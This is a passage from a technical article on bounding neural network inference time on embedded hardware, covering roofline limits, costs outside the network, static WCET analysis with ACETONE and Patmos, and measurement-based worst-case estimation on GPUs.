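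The byte and operation counts need checking too. NVIDIA's profiler can't read all the necessary counters on Jetson boards, so Prashanthi and colleagues checked their formulas for these counts on a desktop GPU. The byte counts were within 10% for all five networks. For MobileNet, a light image classifier, the operation count was 37% too low because the GPU pads the network's narrow layers to blocks of 64 or 128 channels and multiplies the padding too.

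Slowing one clock at a time seems a simpler test, but it does not fully separate the arithmetic and memory limits because they are not independent. A memory-bound layer should respond mainly to the memory clock, yet on the AGX Orin, lowering that clock by a third cut the speed of matrix multiplication by 22% as well as cutting the measured bandwidth by 37%.

All five networks were memory-bound on that board by intensity, performing between 0.7 and 30 operations per byte against a measured ridge point of 89. But memory bandwidth does not explain their speed. The language network BERT ran at 1.28 trillion operations per second, which works out at 62 ms per pass, although moving its 2.6 GB should take only 16 ms. MobileNet took about 18 ms, although moving its data should take only 0.8 ms. On a roofline, "memory-bound" means only that the minimum time to move the data is longer than the minimum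 time to do the arithmetic, and something else can still take most of the time.

### Multiply-accumulate counts as a predictor

Designers often compare networks by their number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each a multiplication followed by an addition. In *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, Lee, Choi and Park (2026) compared this count with measured inference times for ten image classifiers on a board with a four-core processor and found no correlation. In a smaller test of three networks that classify digits, the largest took 3.3 ms, while one with 9.5 times fewer MACs took 6.0 ms.

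They explain the mismatch by operations that the count leaves out, such as slicing arrays and allocating memory. On the board, these took about half of the 2.5 seconds that Xception, a network designed to reduce arithmetic, spent in convolution layers, and Xception ran 3.2 times slower than the larger InceptionV4. On a desktop PC, where these operations took almost no time, Xception ran 2.6 times faster than InceptionV4. The explanation is incomplete, because Xception's convolutions alone took 1.27 seconds on the board, against 0.77 for InceptionV4, even though Xception has fewer MACs.

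A likely reason is the type of convolution. Xception and MobileNet split a convolution into a depthwise step, which filters each channel separately, and a 1×1 step, which mixes the channels. For the 256-channel layer above, the split cuts the operations by a factor of 8.7. But each step reads and writes a full map of activations, so the split version moves 3.28 MB instead of 2.20 MB. At the T5000's rated figures, the split version needs at least 12.0 µs and the original at least 8.0 µs. With the lower limits scaled from the AGX Orin measurements, the split version is faster, at 15 µs against 20 µs, though by far less than a factor of 8.7.

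Operation counts predict inference time well on very simple processors. *Pareto Optimal Benchmarking of AI Models on ARM Cortex Processors* (2026) found that they explained at least 93% of the variation in inference time on three types of Arm microcontroller. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) used formulas for each layer to predict the time of five microcontroller applications, with a largest error of 5.1%. These processors do few operations at once, so memory can usually keep up with their arithmetic. The evidence is less clear in *CARB* (2026), a study of convolutional networks, where latency had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of operations and 0.90 with the total size of the activations.

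### Costs outside the network

A published latency may cover only part of the work. *TurboVLA* (2026), for example, starts timing with the images already in GPU memory and leaves out image preparation, transfer and communication. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed the whole call, including CPU work, for 18 vision-language-action models on a Jetson Thor.

Image preparation, which includes resizing and normalizing, sometimes took a large part of the total time. It took 49 of 254 ms for OpenVLA-OFT. For GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA, its share grew from 12% to 39% as the researchers sped up everything else. A third of GR00T's preparation time went to waking 14 worker threads that had gone to sleep while the GPU was busy, a delay that using a single thread avoids. Copying inputs to the GPU took at most about a millisecond where the benchmark timed it separately.

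Launching kernels also takes time, because the CPU has to issue each one and the GPU can run out of work while it waits. This matters most when kernels are short. Zhang and Ma tested a vision-language model that runs about 1,000 kernels per token, each lasting 28 µs on average. Replaying them as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence that the CPU starts with far fewer commands, made token generation 30% to 38% faster. Language models whose kernels averaged 166 µs gained at most 3.4%.

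After inference, an object detector usually has many overlapping boxes for each object. Filtering software sorts them by confidence and discards any box that overlaps a higher-confidence one too much. In the worst case it compares every pair, making 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. A crowded street can therefore lengthen this step even if the network does the same work on every frame. A fixed limit on the number of boxes makes it possible to bound the filtering time, but the limit has to be high enough that the filter doesn't drop real objects.

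Passing messages between programs also takes time. Grover and colleagues list ROS 2's buffering and serialization (converting a message into a stream of bytes) among the overheads of sensor fusion. A colour image of 1920×1080 pixels occupies 6.2 MB. A core that copies 5 GB/s would take 1.2 ms to copy one such image, and 15 ms to copy one from each of six cameras twice. Programs on the same chip can avoid most of this delay by sharing the image in memory.

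### Moving fewer bytes

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. With 8-bit weights, the shortest time for the Qwen3-8B token falls from 56 to 28 ms, and with 4-bit weights to 14 ms, ignoring the small scaling factors that such formats also store. Quantization rarely changes whether arithmetic or memory limits a layer, because chips also calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits. On the AGX Orin, going from 32 to 16 bits doubled the networks' intensity but also raised the ridge point from 89 to 208.

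The measured speedup depends on which weights are stored in fewer bits. Xu and colleagues reduced the inference time of π0.5, the successor to π0, from 72.8 ms with 16-bit numbers to 47.9 ms with 8-bit weights. Adding 4-bit weights reduced it only to 44.4 ms, because the software used them for part of the language model. GR00T N1.7, with 4-bit weights in the part that generates movements, went from 60.9 to 45.6 ms. Optimization can also change the output. With the 4-bit weights, the similarity between π0.5's movements and the 16-bit version's fell as low as 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. Compiling the mixed 16-bit and 32-bit model could alone flip a command to the gripper, so the development team has to repeat its accuracy and safety tests on the optimized version.

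Layer fusion runs successive layers as one kernel, so intermediate results stay in fast memory. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) describes it as part of standard practice on embedded GPUs. Fusing the depthwise and 1×1 steps above avoids writing and rereading 1.6 MB. This cuts their shortest time from 12.0 to 6.1 µs and makes the light version faster than the original even at rated figures.

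A larger cache can have a similar effect. If the 3×3 convolution's input is already in the cache and its output stays there, only the 0.59 MB of weights comes from DRAM. The intensity rises to about 6,300 operations per byte, and the layer is compute-bound on every module discussed here. The weights of the fully connected layer would fit in the DGX Spark's 24 MB GPU cache, but in a large network, other layers will have replaced them by the next frame. For the language model, 24 MB is less than 0.2% of the data read for each token. A timing guarantee can't include any of these reductions in DRAM traffic if another program can evict the data.

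Processing several inputs in a batch also reduces memory traffic, because the weights are read once for the whole batch. This suits six cameras that capture images simultaneously, but a system with a single camera would have to wait for more frames. The benefit depends on the weights' share of the traffic. Prashanthi and colleagues calculated that the benefit ended at a batch size of two for a YOLO object detector, where weights made up 2.3% of the traffic, but continued to about 1,024 for a small text network, where they made up 87%.

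### Does memory matter more than arithmetic?

The optimized π0.5 allows a direct test of whether arithmetic or memory limits inference. The model encodes the camera images, processes them together with the instruction, and then generates movements by denoising, or refining random values over several passes. The table compares the times Xu and colleagues measured on the Jetson Thor with the two roofline limits. It assumes ten denoising passes, the number implied by their timings.

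| Stage | Measured (ms) | Arithmetic limit (ms) | Limit from reading weights (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoding | 5.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Image and prompt processing | 15.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Ten denoising passes | 19.2 | 0.2 | 11.8 |
| Whole call | 44.4 | 3.5 | 17.5 |

Reading the weights takes five times as long as the arithmetic, so the claim holds here. But reading them accounts for only 39% of the call's time. Much of the rest goes to small kernels for normalization, attention and converting number formats. These mostly move intermediate results, which the last column leaves out, so part of that time is probably memory traffic too. Before any optimization, the same call took 318 ms, and inefficient software mattered far more than either limit.

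Memory limits inference most clearly when a pass handles few tokens. Denoising in the two optimized models performed only 20 to 150 operations per byte of weights. Grover and colleagues classify such controllers as limited by compute, but the measurements on Thor contradict that for small action chunks. Memory limits inference even more when a model generates tokens one by one. VLA-0 generates 208 tokens per call and took 6.3 seconds, 99% of it in token generation. In four of the tested configurations, the number of tokens generated depends on the scene, and their times varied by 12% to 122% over 24 frames, so a time bound for them also needs a limit on the number of tokens.

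The claim that memory limits inference is weakest for large convolutions and for stages that process many image patches or prompt tokens together. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) classified every kernel of four robot models on an RTX 4090, which has a ridge point of 164. Two models spent 58% and 62% of their GPU time in memory-bound kernels. The other two, which process long sequences, spent 84% and 77% in compute-bound kernels. Prompt processing can also take most of the time on embedded chips. In *LiteVLA-H* (2026), it took 47.8 of the 50.7 ms needed for a single action token on an AGX Orin.

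Whether arithmetic or memory limits inference can depend as much on the chip as on the network. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calculated that π0's image encoder performs 321 operations per byte and its language model 543. Both are compute-bound on most GPUs but memory-bound on the Jetson Thor, which combines fast arithmetic with slower, low-power memory. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates a minimum time for one network of 108 ms on an RTX 5090, limited by arithmetic, and 340 ms on the Thor, limited by memory. The calculation assumes slightly faster arithmetic on the Thor, so the whole difference comes from bandwidth. (The measured time on the RTX 5090 was 225 ms, about twice the calculated minimum.) The AMD chip in *VLA-HWBench* has nearly the same bandwidth as the Thor, but its 16-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times slower, so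 arithmetic limits prompt processing in π0.5, which needs at least 49 ms for arithmetic and 15 ms for memory.

Batch size can also move a model across the ridge point. In *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), generating eight candidate movements at once with π0.5 raised arithmetic intensity to 240 operations per byte, past the Jetson Orin's ridge point of 207.5. On the Thor, the model was still memory-bound with 20 candidates.

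These calculations assume that no other program is using the memory. If another program takes half the bandwidth, the shortest possible time for the Qwen3-8B token doubles to 111 ms, while a layer far to the right of the ridge point may hardly slow down.

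## Computing a worst-case bound from the code

A roofline calculation gives the shortest time a network can take, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. Static WCET analysis computes one without running the program. A tool reads the machine code, combines it with a model of the processor and finds the slowest path the code allows. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) describes a small open-source tool of this kind for two cheap microcontrollers and checks its bounds against measurements on both.

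### From machine code to the slowest path

The tool first splits the program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor can enter only at the first instruction and leave only at the last. A control-flow graph links the blocks, with one arrow for each possible jump, call or return. The table shows such a graph, with invented cycle counts, for a single neuron with 64 inputs. The code skips inputs that are zero.

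| Block | Work | Cycles | Next block | Runs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set the sum to zero | 6 | B | 1 |
| B | Check whether any inputs remain | 3 | C or F | 65 |
| C | Load the next input and test for zero | 4 | D or E | 64 |
| D | Multiply by the weight and add to the sum | 8 | E | 64 |
| E | Move on to the next input | 2 | B | 64 |
| F | Store the sum | 5 | end | 1 |

Next, every loop needs an iteration limit, because a single loop without one makes the bound infinite. A compiler can often work out the limit of a simple counting loop, and the programmer has to annotate the others. If an annotation is too low, the bound is unsafe.

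The tool then finds the longest time each block can take, which depends on what the caches hold when the block starts. For each point in the program, it works out which cache lines (the small blocks of memory that a cache loads as a unit) must be in the cache whichever path led there. Where two paths meet, it keeps only the lines that must be present on both. On a simple chip, it assumes that accesses to those lines are fast and all others are slow. This is called abstract interpretation because the tool runs the program on descriptions of many possible states at once instead of on one actual state.

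Tools analyse the first iteration of a loop separately from the rest to avoid counting the same cache misses in every iteration. On the ESP32-C6, one of the two microcontrollers, an instruction fetch that misses the cache takes 347 cycles. If the neuron's loop fills two cache lines and the tool cannot rule out a miss in any iteration, it has to add 2 × 64 × 347 = 44,416 cycles to a loop that otherwise takes about 1,100. If the first iteration loads both lines and nothing evicts them, the misses add only 694 cycles.

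Pipelines are harder to summarize than caches. A pipelined processor starts an instruction before earlier ones have finished, so the time for a block also depends on the instructions before it. No one has found a compact way to represent many pipeline states together, so for a complex processor the tool may have to follow millions of them through a single block. Hölscher and colleagues avoid the problem by supporting only simple chips and assuming that each instruction takes its slowest measured time.

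The last step finds the slowest path. The neuron's loop has 2⁶⁴ possible paths, since each input may or may not be zero, so the tool doesn't list them. Instead it treats the number of times each block runs as an unknown and solves an integer linear program. With a lower-case letter for each block's count, the tool maximizes

6a + 3b + 4c + 8d + 2e + 5f

subject to

a = 1, b = a + e, b = c + f, e = c, d ≤ c, c ≤ 64a

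The first constraint is that the program starts once. The next four are flow constraints, which require the program to leave each block as often as it enters. For example, it enters B from A or E and leaves for C or F. The last is the loop limit. The maximum is 6 + 195 + 256 + 512 + 128 + 5 = 1,102 cycles, or 1,796 with the two cache misses.

Shortcuts that depend on the data do not lower the worst-case bound. If half of the inputs are zero, the neuron takes 846 cycles, not counting cache misses, but the bound remains 1,102. Removing the test for zero would lower the bound to 1,038 if the test takes one of the four cycles in block C.

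In tests on the ESP32-C6, the bound for a program that multiplies two 20×20 matrices was 143,211 cycles, 1.4 times the longest measured run of 99,815. For an image transform with fixed loops, the bound was 1.1 times the measured time. But for a sorting program, whose work depends on the order of its input, it was 367 times the measured time. Hölscher and colleagues ran each program with only one input, so an unfavourable input might make the sort take longer and reduce that ratio.

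A bound is also only as good as the processor model. Broman (2017) notes in *A Brief Overview of the KTA WCET Tool* that even an exact result is exact only for the model, and that it is hard to prove the model matches the hardware. Hölscher and colleagues took their instruction costs from measurements and warn that an error in them would affect every bound without being detected. Their tool does detect other problems, such as a library routine it cannot analyse. On the second microcontroller, it flagged eight bounds as unsafe, and measured times exceeded five of them. No measured time exceeded a bound that the tool reported as safe.

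### When a faster event lengthens the run

On some processors, it isn't safe to assume a cache miss whenever the tool can't prove a hit. The reason is timing anomalies, in which an event that is faster locally makes the whole run slower. For example, suppose a processor with two execution units runs four instructions. A runs on unit 1 and takes 1 cycle on a cache hit or 4 on a miss. B depends on A's result and runs on unit 2 for 5 cycles. C also runs on unit 2, for 3 cycles, and becomes ready at cycle 2. D depends on C's result and runs on unit 1 for 6 cycles.

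```
A hits the cache: 15 cycles
  unit 1   A........DDDDDD
  unit 2   .BBBBBCCC......

A misses the cache: 11 cycles
  unit 1   AAAA.DDDDDD
  unit 2   ..CCCBBBBB.
```

After a hit, B takes unit 2 first, and C and D have to wait. After a miss, C runs first. The hit saves 3 cycles on A but makes the whole run 4 cycles longer, so an analysis that assumed a miss would give 11 cycles, which is too low. A safe analysis has to follow both cases, and 20 uncertain accesses in a row can produce about a million combinations. The starting state raises the same difficulty. AbsInt's *Analyzing execution time with aiT*, which describes a commercial analyser, notes that an empty cache is not the worst starting state on some processors.

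Analysis is much easier on a processor with timing compositionality. *MultiVic* (2025) explains that this property makes it safe to analyse components separately and derive the overall WCET from their individual worst cases. An engineer can then calculate the execution time as if every access were a cache hit and add a fixed penalty for each possible miss. Without compositionality, that sum may be too low, because a delay can change the order of later events. Adding an allowance for interference from other cores also requires compositionality.

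### Why a fixed network suits the analysis

A feed-forward network, in which data passes through the layers once, is close to ideal for this method. A fully connected layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs always performs 8,192 multiplications. The layer sizes set every loop limit, and the memory addresses depend on loop counters, not on the image. Few branches depend on data. One is the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the tool can assume that its slower branch always runs.

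Most of the obstacles come from the software around the network. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang et al., 2020) points out that an interpreter, an operating system or general code written to run any network can prevent a tool from reconstructing the control-flow graph. TensorFlow Lite, a common framework for small devices, uses a runtime that needs an operating system. The usual remedy is to generate C code that runs only one network and needs neither a runtime nor an operating system.

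### When the amount of work depends on the input

The amount of work varies from run to run in some networks. A bound is still possible if the code limits that work, although the bound may be far above the usual time.

| Source of variation | Problem for the bound | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit, where the network stops once it is confident | The slowest path runs every layer | Budget for all layers, or fix the exit point |
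| Sparse computation, which skips zeros or empty space | A full scene may leave nothing to skip | Budget for dense input, or cap the number of active positions |
| Number of detected objects | Later stages repeat for each object | Cap the number of objects |
| Dynamic shapes, such as images of varying size | Loop limits and memory use change at run time | Resize or pad to one shape, or bound the largest of a few allowed shapes |
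| Open-ended token generation | The model itself decides when to stop | Cap the prompt length and the number of tokens |

The deadline determines the cap. Suppose a detector has a bound of 30 ms, and a second network examines each detected object in at most 1.5 ms. With a deadline of 50 ms, the system has time for (50 − 30) / 1.5 ≈ 13.3 objects, so the cap is 13. The programmer has to write this limit into the loop so that the tool can use it and no input can exceed it. The choice of which objects to leave out also affects safety. Discarding the least confident detections might drop a half-hidden pedestrian close to the car, so ranking objects by distance or time to collision may be better.

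The calculation for a language model is similar. If reading the prompt takes at most 40 ms and each token takes at most 6 ms, a 100 ms deadline allows ten tokens. The 6 ms bound has to cover the last token, which takes the longest. Cutting off a sentence after ten tokens may leave the robot with no usable command, which is a reason to choose a fixed-length output format.

Early exits and sparse computation can save energy and free time for less critical tasks, but they can shorten the guaranteed execution time only if the code also limits how much work remains in the worst case.

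### ACETONE, a code generator for aircraft

The most developed example of this approach in aviation is ACETONE, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) present it as a generator that turns a trained feed-forward network into C code with the same behaviour. OTAWA, an open-source analyser, can then compute a WCET bound for that code. Aviation standards also require that an assessor be able to trace each part of the program back to the network's description.

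An early version, in ETR's *Session des doctorants* (2021), handled only fully connected networks. It combined 93 lines of fixed C with generated files that held the layer sizes and weights. The team compared its outputs with those of Keras, the framework used for training, for 100 network designs on 1,000 samples each. They also computed bounds of 29.3 million and 136.7 million cycles for two designs of a network that helps drones avoid collisions. The second design has about twice as many weights, yet its bound is 4.7 times as high. A plausible reason is that every layer shared the same loops. If each loop had a single limit, set by the widest layer, the analysis would have counted 128 neurons even for layers with only 16. Separate code for each layer avoids this overestimate.

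Code that is easy to analyse can be slow. In rough timings of the two collision-avoidance networks, C code generated by Keras2C, a tool by Conlin and colleagues, ran 18 and 25 times faster on average than ACETONE's. But OTAWA could not bound the Keras2C code, because it called library functions with unknown loop limits. The ACETONE team later concentrated on convolutions. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that rewriting convolutions as matrix multiplications halved the measured time on average. A version that divides the matrices into blocks to fit the caches and vector registers cut it by 98%. According to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), the work also produced a way to predict the number of memory accesses and cache misses in the blocked version, as a step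 towards a static bound for it.

Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, spread a network over several processor cores. They chose cores because aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators. Their method has four steps:

1. OTAWA computes a bound for each layer separately.
2. A scheduler assigns every layer to a core and fixes the order in advance. It may run a layer on two cores if that costs less than copying the result.
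3. ACETONE writes one C function per core, with extra code to pass data through shared memory. A flag for each direction between two cores stops the receiver from reading too early and the sender from overwriting data still in use.
4. The analyst adds up the bounds along each core. Wherever cores wait for one another, all of them continue from the latest finishing time.

Finding the shortest schedule is hard. On random graphs of 50 layers, an exact solver took an average of at least 54 minutes and often reached its one-hour limit. A heuristic gave similar schedules when there were many cores and was up to ten times faster. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues used the heuristic for their main test.

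That test used a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with modules of four independent branches. The sequential bound was 2.90×10¹⁰ cycles, and the four-core bound was 8% lower, at 2.68×10¹⁰. For the segment containing the branches, the bound fell by 46%. Cycle counts in the table are in billions.

| Part of the network | Bound, one core | Bound, four cores | Measured, one core | Measured, four cores |
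|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large convolutions | 24.1 | 24.1 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Parallel segment | 4.81 | 2.60 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Whole network | 29.0 | 26.8 | 2.42 | 2.22 |

The overall gain is small because two convolutions near the start make up about 83% of the sequential bound, and the scheduler cannot split a layer across cores. Even if the parallel segment took no time, the bound would fall by only 17%. Dividing the two convolutions evenly among the four cores would reduce the whole bound to about 0.9×10¹⁰ cycles, if copying data between cores took little time. ACETONE does not split layers automatically, so the user has to do this before generating the code.

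The bounds and the measurements come from different processors. OTAWA has no model of the Arm cores on the test board, a Texas Instruments Keystone II, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues computed the bounds for a simpler Arm microcontroller. The bounds are about 12 times the measured times, but because the processors differ, this ratio does not show how tight the bounds are. Nor do the bounds guarantee timing on the board. Only the relative gains are comparable. In the parallel segment, the measured gain was 31%, compared with 46% for the bounds, a difference the team attributes to cores waiting until it was safe to overwrite shared data. The reported 8% measured gain for the whole network is doubtful because the four-core times for the convolutions and the parallel segment already add up to more than the reported total. The layer times suggest a gain nearer 4%.

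The other gap is interference between cores, which the method covers by adding a margin to every computed WCET without analysing how large the margin must be. On the board, one convolution in the first module took 21% longer when other cores were active, and the step that loads the input took 3.4 times as long. A uniform margin of 20% would have been too small for both. These figures come from the longest of only ten measurements, so the true worst case may be higher.

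At an assumed clock speed of 1 GHz, the four-core version would need more than two seconds per image. ACETONE currently suits small networks such as the collision-avoidance ones better than camera networks with a 100 ms budget.

### Generating C for a predictable processor

Pearce and colleagues removed the mismatch between the processor analysed and the one used by generating C for Patmos, a research processor designed to make timing easy to analyse. Their generator, also called Keras2C, is unrelated to Conlin's. Their main example steers a small racing car that needs a command every 100 ms. The network has 24,320 connections, and its worst-case bound at 50 MHz was 82.83 ms, which leaves about 17 ms for reading the sensor and sending the command.

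The car could meet its deadline with fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions with integers, but not with floating-point arithmetic. The bound was 82.83 ms in fixed point and 3,235 ms in floating point, partly because the duration of floating-point operations is hard to predict. LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, had a fixed-point bound of 752 ms, so even simple image processing was too slow for a 100 ms deadline on this processor.

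Predictable code can also help where no static bound is available. Pearce and colleagues ran the racing network a million times on a Raspberry Pi. The generated C took 0.98 ms on average, about ten times as long as TensorFlow Lite's 0.10 ms, but its slowest run took 1.40 ms, 38% less than TensorFlow Lite's 2.27 ms. Both maximums are observed values, not bounds. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* applies similar code generation to several networks that exchange data.

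Larger networks expose a weakness in the cache analysis. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues generated C for a 3-million-parameter network that removes background noise from speech. On Patmos, the bound was 64.4 million cycles, 2.25 times the measured 28.6 million. The tool could not determine the address of any data access outside the stack, so it counted each one as slow. These accesses account for 36.5 million cycles of the bound, more than the whole measured run. The addresses in a fixed network follow a regular pattern, so a better address analysis could probably tighten the bound.

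Cerioli and colleagues conclude that processing meets its deadline, but the worst-case bound is 0.80 s at the board's clock speed of 80 MHz. If the microphone samples at 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, the network receives a new frame every 16 ms, and this prototype would be about 50 times too slow for live sound.

### Why the method does not carry over to commercial GPUs

A network does the same multiplications on a GPU as on a CPU, and its loop limits are just as easy to find. The GPU is harder to analyse because of the processor model and the assumptions behind the analysis. AbsInt requires a task to be sequential code, with no threads, parallelism or outside interference. Its tool also excludes dynamic memory allocation, and its bound omits the effects of coprocessors, which the engineer must assess separately. If a CPU program runs a network on a GPU, the tool can bound the time taken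 by the instructions that start the work, but not the wait for the result.

A GPU kernel runs as thousands of threads. Hardware schedulers switch between groups of threads whenever one is waiting for data, so the order of memory accesses depends on earlier delays. That order affects which data stays in the shared cache. A small delay can therefore change the order of much later events, as in the four-instruction example, so an analyst can't assume that the sum of local worst cases is a safe bound.

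Building a model would also require details that GPU makers generally do not publish, such as how the schedulers choose between threads and how the caches replace data. Hölscher and colleagues had to work out by experiment how the undocumented caches of two simple microcontrollers behave. A GPU has many more interacting parts, and its vendor's closed libraries may select different kernels after a software update. Engineers who need a commercial GPU therefore usually have to estimate the worst case from measurements.

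## Estimating the worst case from measurements

Engineers estimate the worst case on a commercial GPU by running the network many times and extrapolating from the recorded execution times. The result is weaker than a WCET bound because it is an estimate with a stated probability and holds only for conditions like those in the tests.

### Freezing the build and the clocks

Compiling the same network twice can produce programs that run at different speeds. In *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, Shafi, Pandit and colleagues used TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, to build ResNet-18 three times for an older Jetson board. The three builds averaged 3.93, 5.34 and 6.21 ms per image. TensorRT times several candidate kernels for each layer and keeps the fastest, so noise in those timings can change its choice. In one layer, the second build's kernel was only 0.2% faster than the first build's.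 Near-ties like this hardly explain a 58% difference in total time, and the clock speed was not fixed. But when they made the compiler reuse its recorded choices, the three builds' times differed by no more than 0.01 ms. Without that step, builds also gave different labels for up to 0.8% of test images.

According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, TensorRT still chooses kernels by timing them, and an editable cache can make builds reproducible. The simplest precaution is to build once, then test and ship that file. Any new build, compiler version or driver requires new measurements.

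A GPU normally lowers its clock when idle and raises it under load. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarking* warns that two runs of the same compiled network on the same GPU can differ by tens of percent if the clock is locked in only one of them. Even a locked clock drops if the chip exceeds its power limit or gets too hot, which for most NVIDIA GPUs means about 85 °C. The engineer should therefore lock the clock at a frequency the chip can sustain in the hottest conditions it will run in, and log the clock and temperature with every run.

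*Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) is a good example of how to document test conditions. For its tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, it lists the TensorRT and system software versions, the 15 W power mode, and the GPU and memory clocks (624.75 and 2,133 MHz). However, it reports medians, which are suitable for comparing speeds but do not show the slow runs that matter for a deadline.

The way the CPU waits for the GPU also affects the measured times. A thread that sleeps until the GPU finishes frees its core for other work, but takes a variable time to wake up. Checking continuously gives steadier times but keeps the core occupied. The test has to use the same waiting method as the product. It should also cover several boards, since *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) cites earlier work in which inference times differed significantly between units of the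 same Jetson model.

### Choosing inputs and starting conditions

Random numbers are adequate test inputs for networks that do the same work on every frame. Other networks need inputs that trigger their slow paths. Liu and colleagues counted the operations in several networks for image widths up to 720 pixels and heights up to 1,280, in steps of 10. The count never changed for SSD, an object detector that resizes every image to one fixed size. Faster R-CNN, a detector that accepts a range of sizes, needed the most operations for some of the small images, because its preparation step enlarges them. Testing only the largest image would therefore miss the peak. All-zero images are also a poor choice because they flip fewer bits in memory, so the GPU uses less power and may keep a higher clock speed than it would with real images.

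Benchmarks usually discard the first runs, which include one-off work such as allocating memory. The GPU's clock speed may also still be rising during these runs, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *First batch after idle / between workloads is much slower*. Discarding them is reasonable for a lane-keeping network that runs continuously, as long as the car waits for the warm-up to finish before relying on the network. A network that runs only when the driver starts to park starts cold every time, so the engineer should measure its first run after start-up, after idle gaps of various lengths and after other programs have used the GPU.

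The interval between runs can also affect the measured times. A GPU that idles between frames uses less power on average and may run each frame faster than under continuous load. The test should therefore run at the product's frame rate, with the product's other software active.

### Recording every run

Averages and percentiles can hide the runs that miss a deadline. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) timed a TensorRT network in five sessions of 100 runs each. The 99th percentile, averaged over the sessions, was 1.276 ms, but the slowest run took 3.924 ms. At 30 runs per second, the slowest 1% amounts to 18 runs a minute.

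In much longer tests, Sinha and colleagues ran five image classifiers on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and recorded 50,000 runs of each after 5,000 warm-up runs. The test images were already in GPU memory. A program on a reserved CPU core launched each run, while other cores ran programs that used the disk and memory heavily. For four of the networks, the slowest run took 1.05 to 2.15 ms longer than the fastest. For EfficientNet-B0, the difference was 97.99 ms, although the median run took 0.832 ms.

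The researchers attribute these delays to the CPU side. Every run depends on calls to NVIDIA's driver, which has no timing guarantees, and activity on other cores can delay those calls even when nothing else uses the reserved core. For example, when one core changes how memory is mapped, other cores may have to stop and discard their stored address translations. When the GPU started each run itself, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs fell to 9–86 µs for all five networks, which supports this explanation. The long delays also recurred in repeat tests, and on the IGX Thor, an embedded platform, they persisted when the CPU checked continuously for completion.

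### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that a network runs a million times without exceeding its time limit. If the true probability of an overrun is p per run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the test rules out every p that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest p it leaves open satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

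because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A million clean runs therefore support only a probability below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per run.

| Runs without an overrun | Test time at 30 runs per second | Highest overrun probability not ruled out | Overruns per hour at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.6 minutes | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 32 |
| 1 million | 9.3 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 39 days | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 |
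| 3 billion | 3.2 years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 |

One overrun in the million runs would raise the limit to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The same calculation applies to the slowest time in any test. After 50,000 independent runs, the probability that the next run will be slower than all of them may still be 6 × 10⁻⁵, which at 30 runs per second means about six such runs an hour.

Runs on a real system are rarely independent, so a test usually provides less evidence than the table implies. If a background job slows inference once an hour, a nine-hour test samples that job only about nine times, however many frames it records. Ten shorter tests after different restarts and at different temperatures may reveal more than one long test.

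The engineer then adds a margin for known differences between the tests and normal operation. A customary 20% is hard to justify without evidence, and for ACETONE's multi-core code it would have been too small. A margin built from measured effects is better. Suppose the slowest run took 9.0 ms at 1,000 MHz, and the chip may fall to 900 MHz when hot. Scaling the whole time by the clock ratio gives 10.0 ms. If the slowest of five boards was 4% slower than the test board, the estimate becomes 10.4 ms. Competing memory traffic needs separate tests. No reasonable margin would cover a 98 ms stall in a network that otherwise takes 0.8 ms, so the designer has to remove the cause or plan for late results.

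### Measuring the parts separately

A test of the whole program covers only the paths that its inputs happen to take. Hybrid analysis can cover other paths by combining measurements with the structure of the code:

1. The engineer divides the program into parts and places a timestamp at each boundary.
2. The tests give the longest time seen for each part.
3. The code, or an annotation, gives the largest number of times each part can run.
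4. A tool finds the slowest path, using the same kind of integer linear program as static analysis but with measured times in place of computed ones.

For example, the detector from the previous section might be followed by a second network that examines up to 13 objects. In tests, the detector takes at most 28 ms and the second network at most 1.4 ms per object. No test image contains more than eight objects, and the slowest complete run takes 38 ms. The hybrid estimate is 28 + 13 × 1.4 = 46.2 ms, which allows for a street more crowded than any in the tests.

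This estimate can be too high, because the slowest runs of the parts may never coincide. It can also be too low, because the tests may not have produced the worst starting state for some part, or because a delay in one part may make another part run longer, as in the timing anomalies described earlier.

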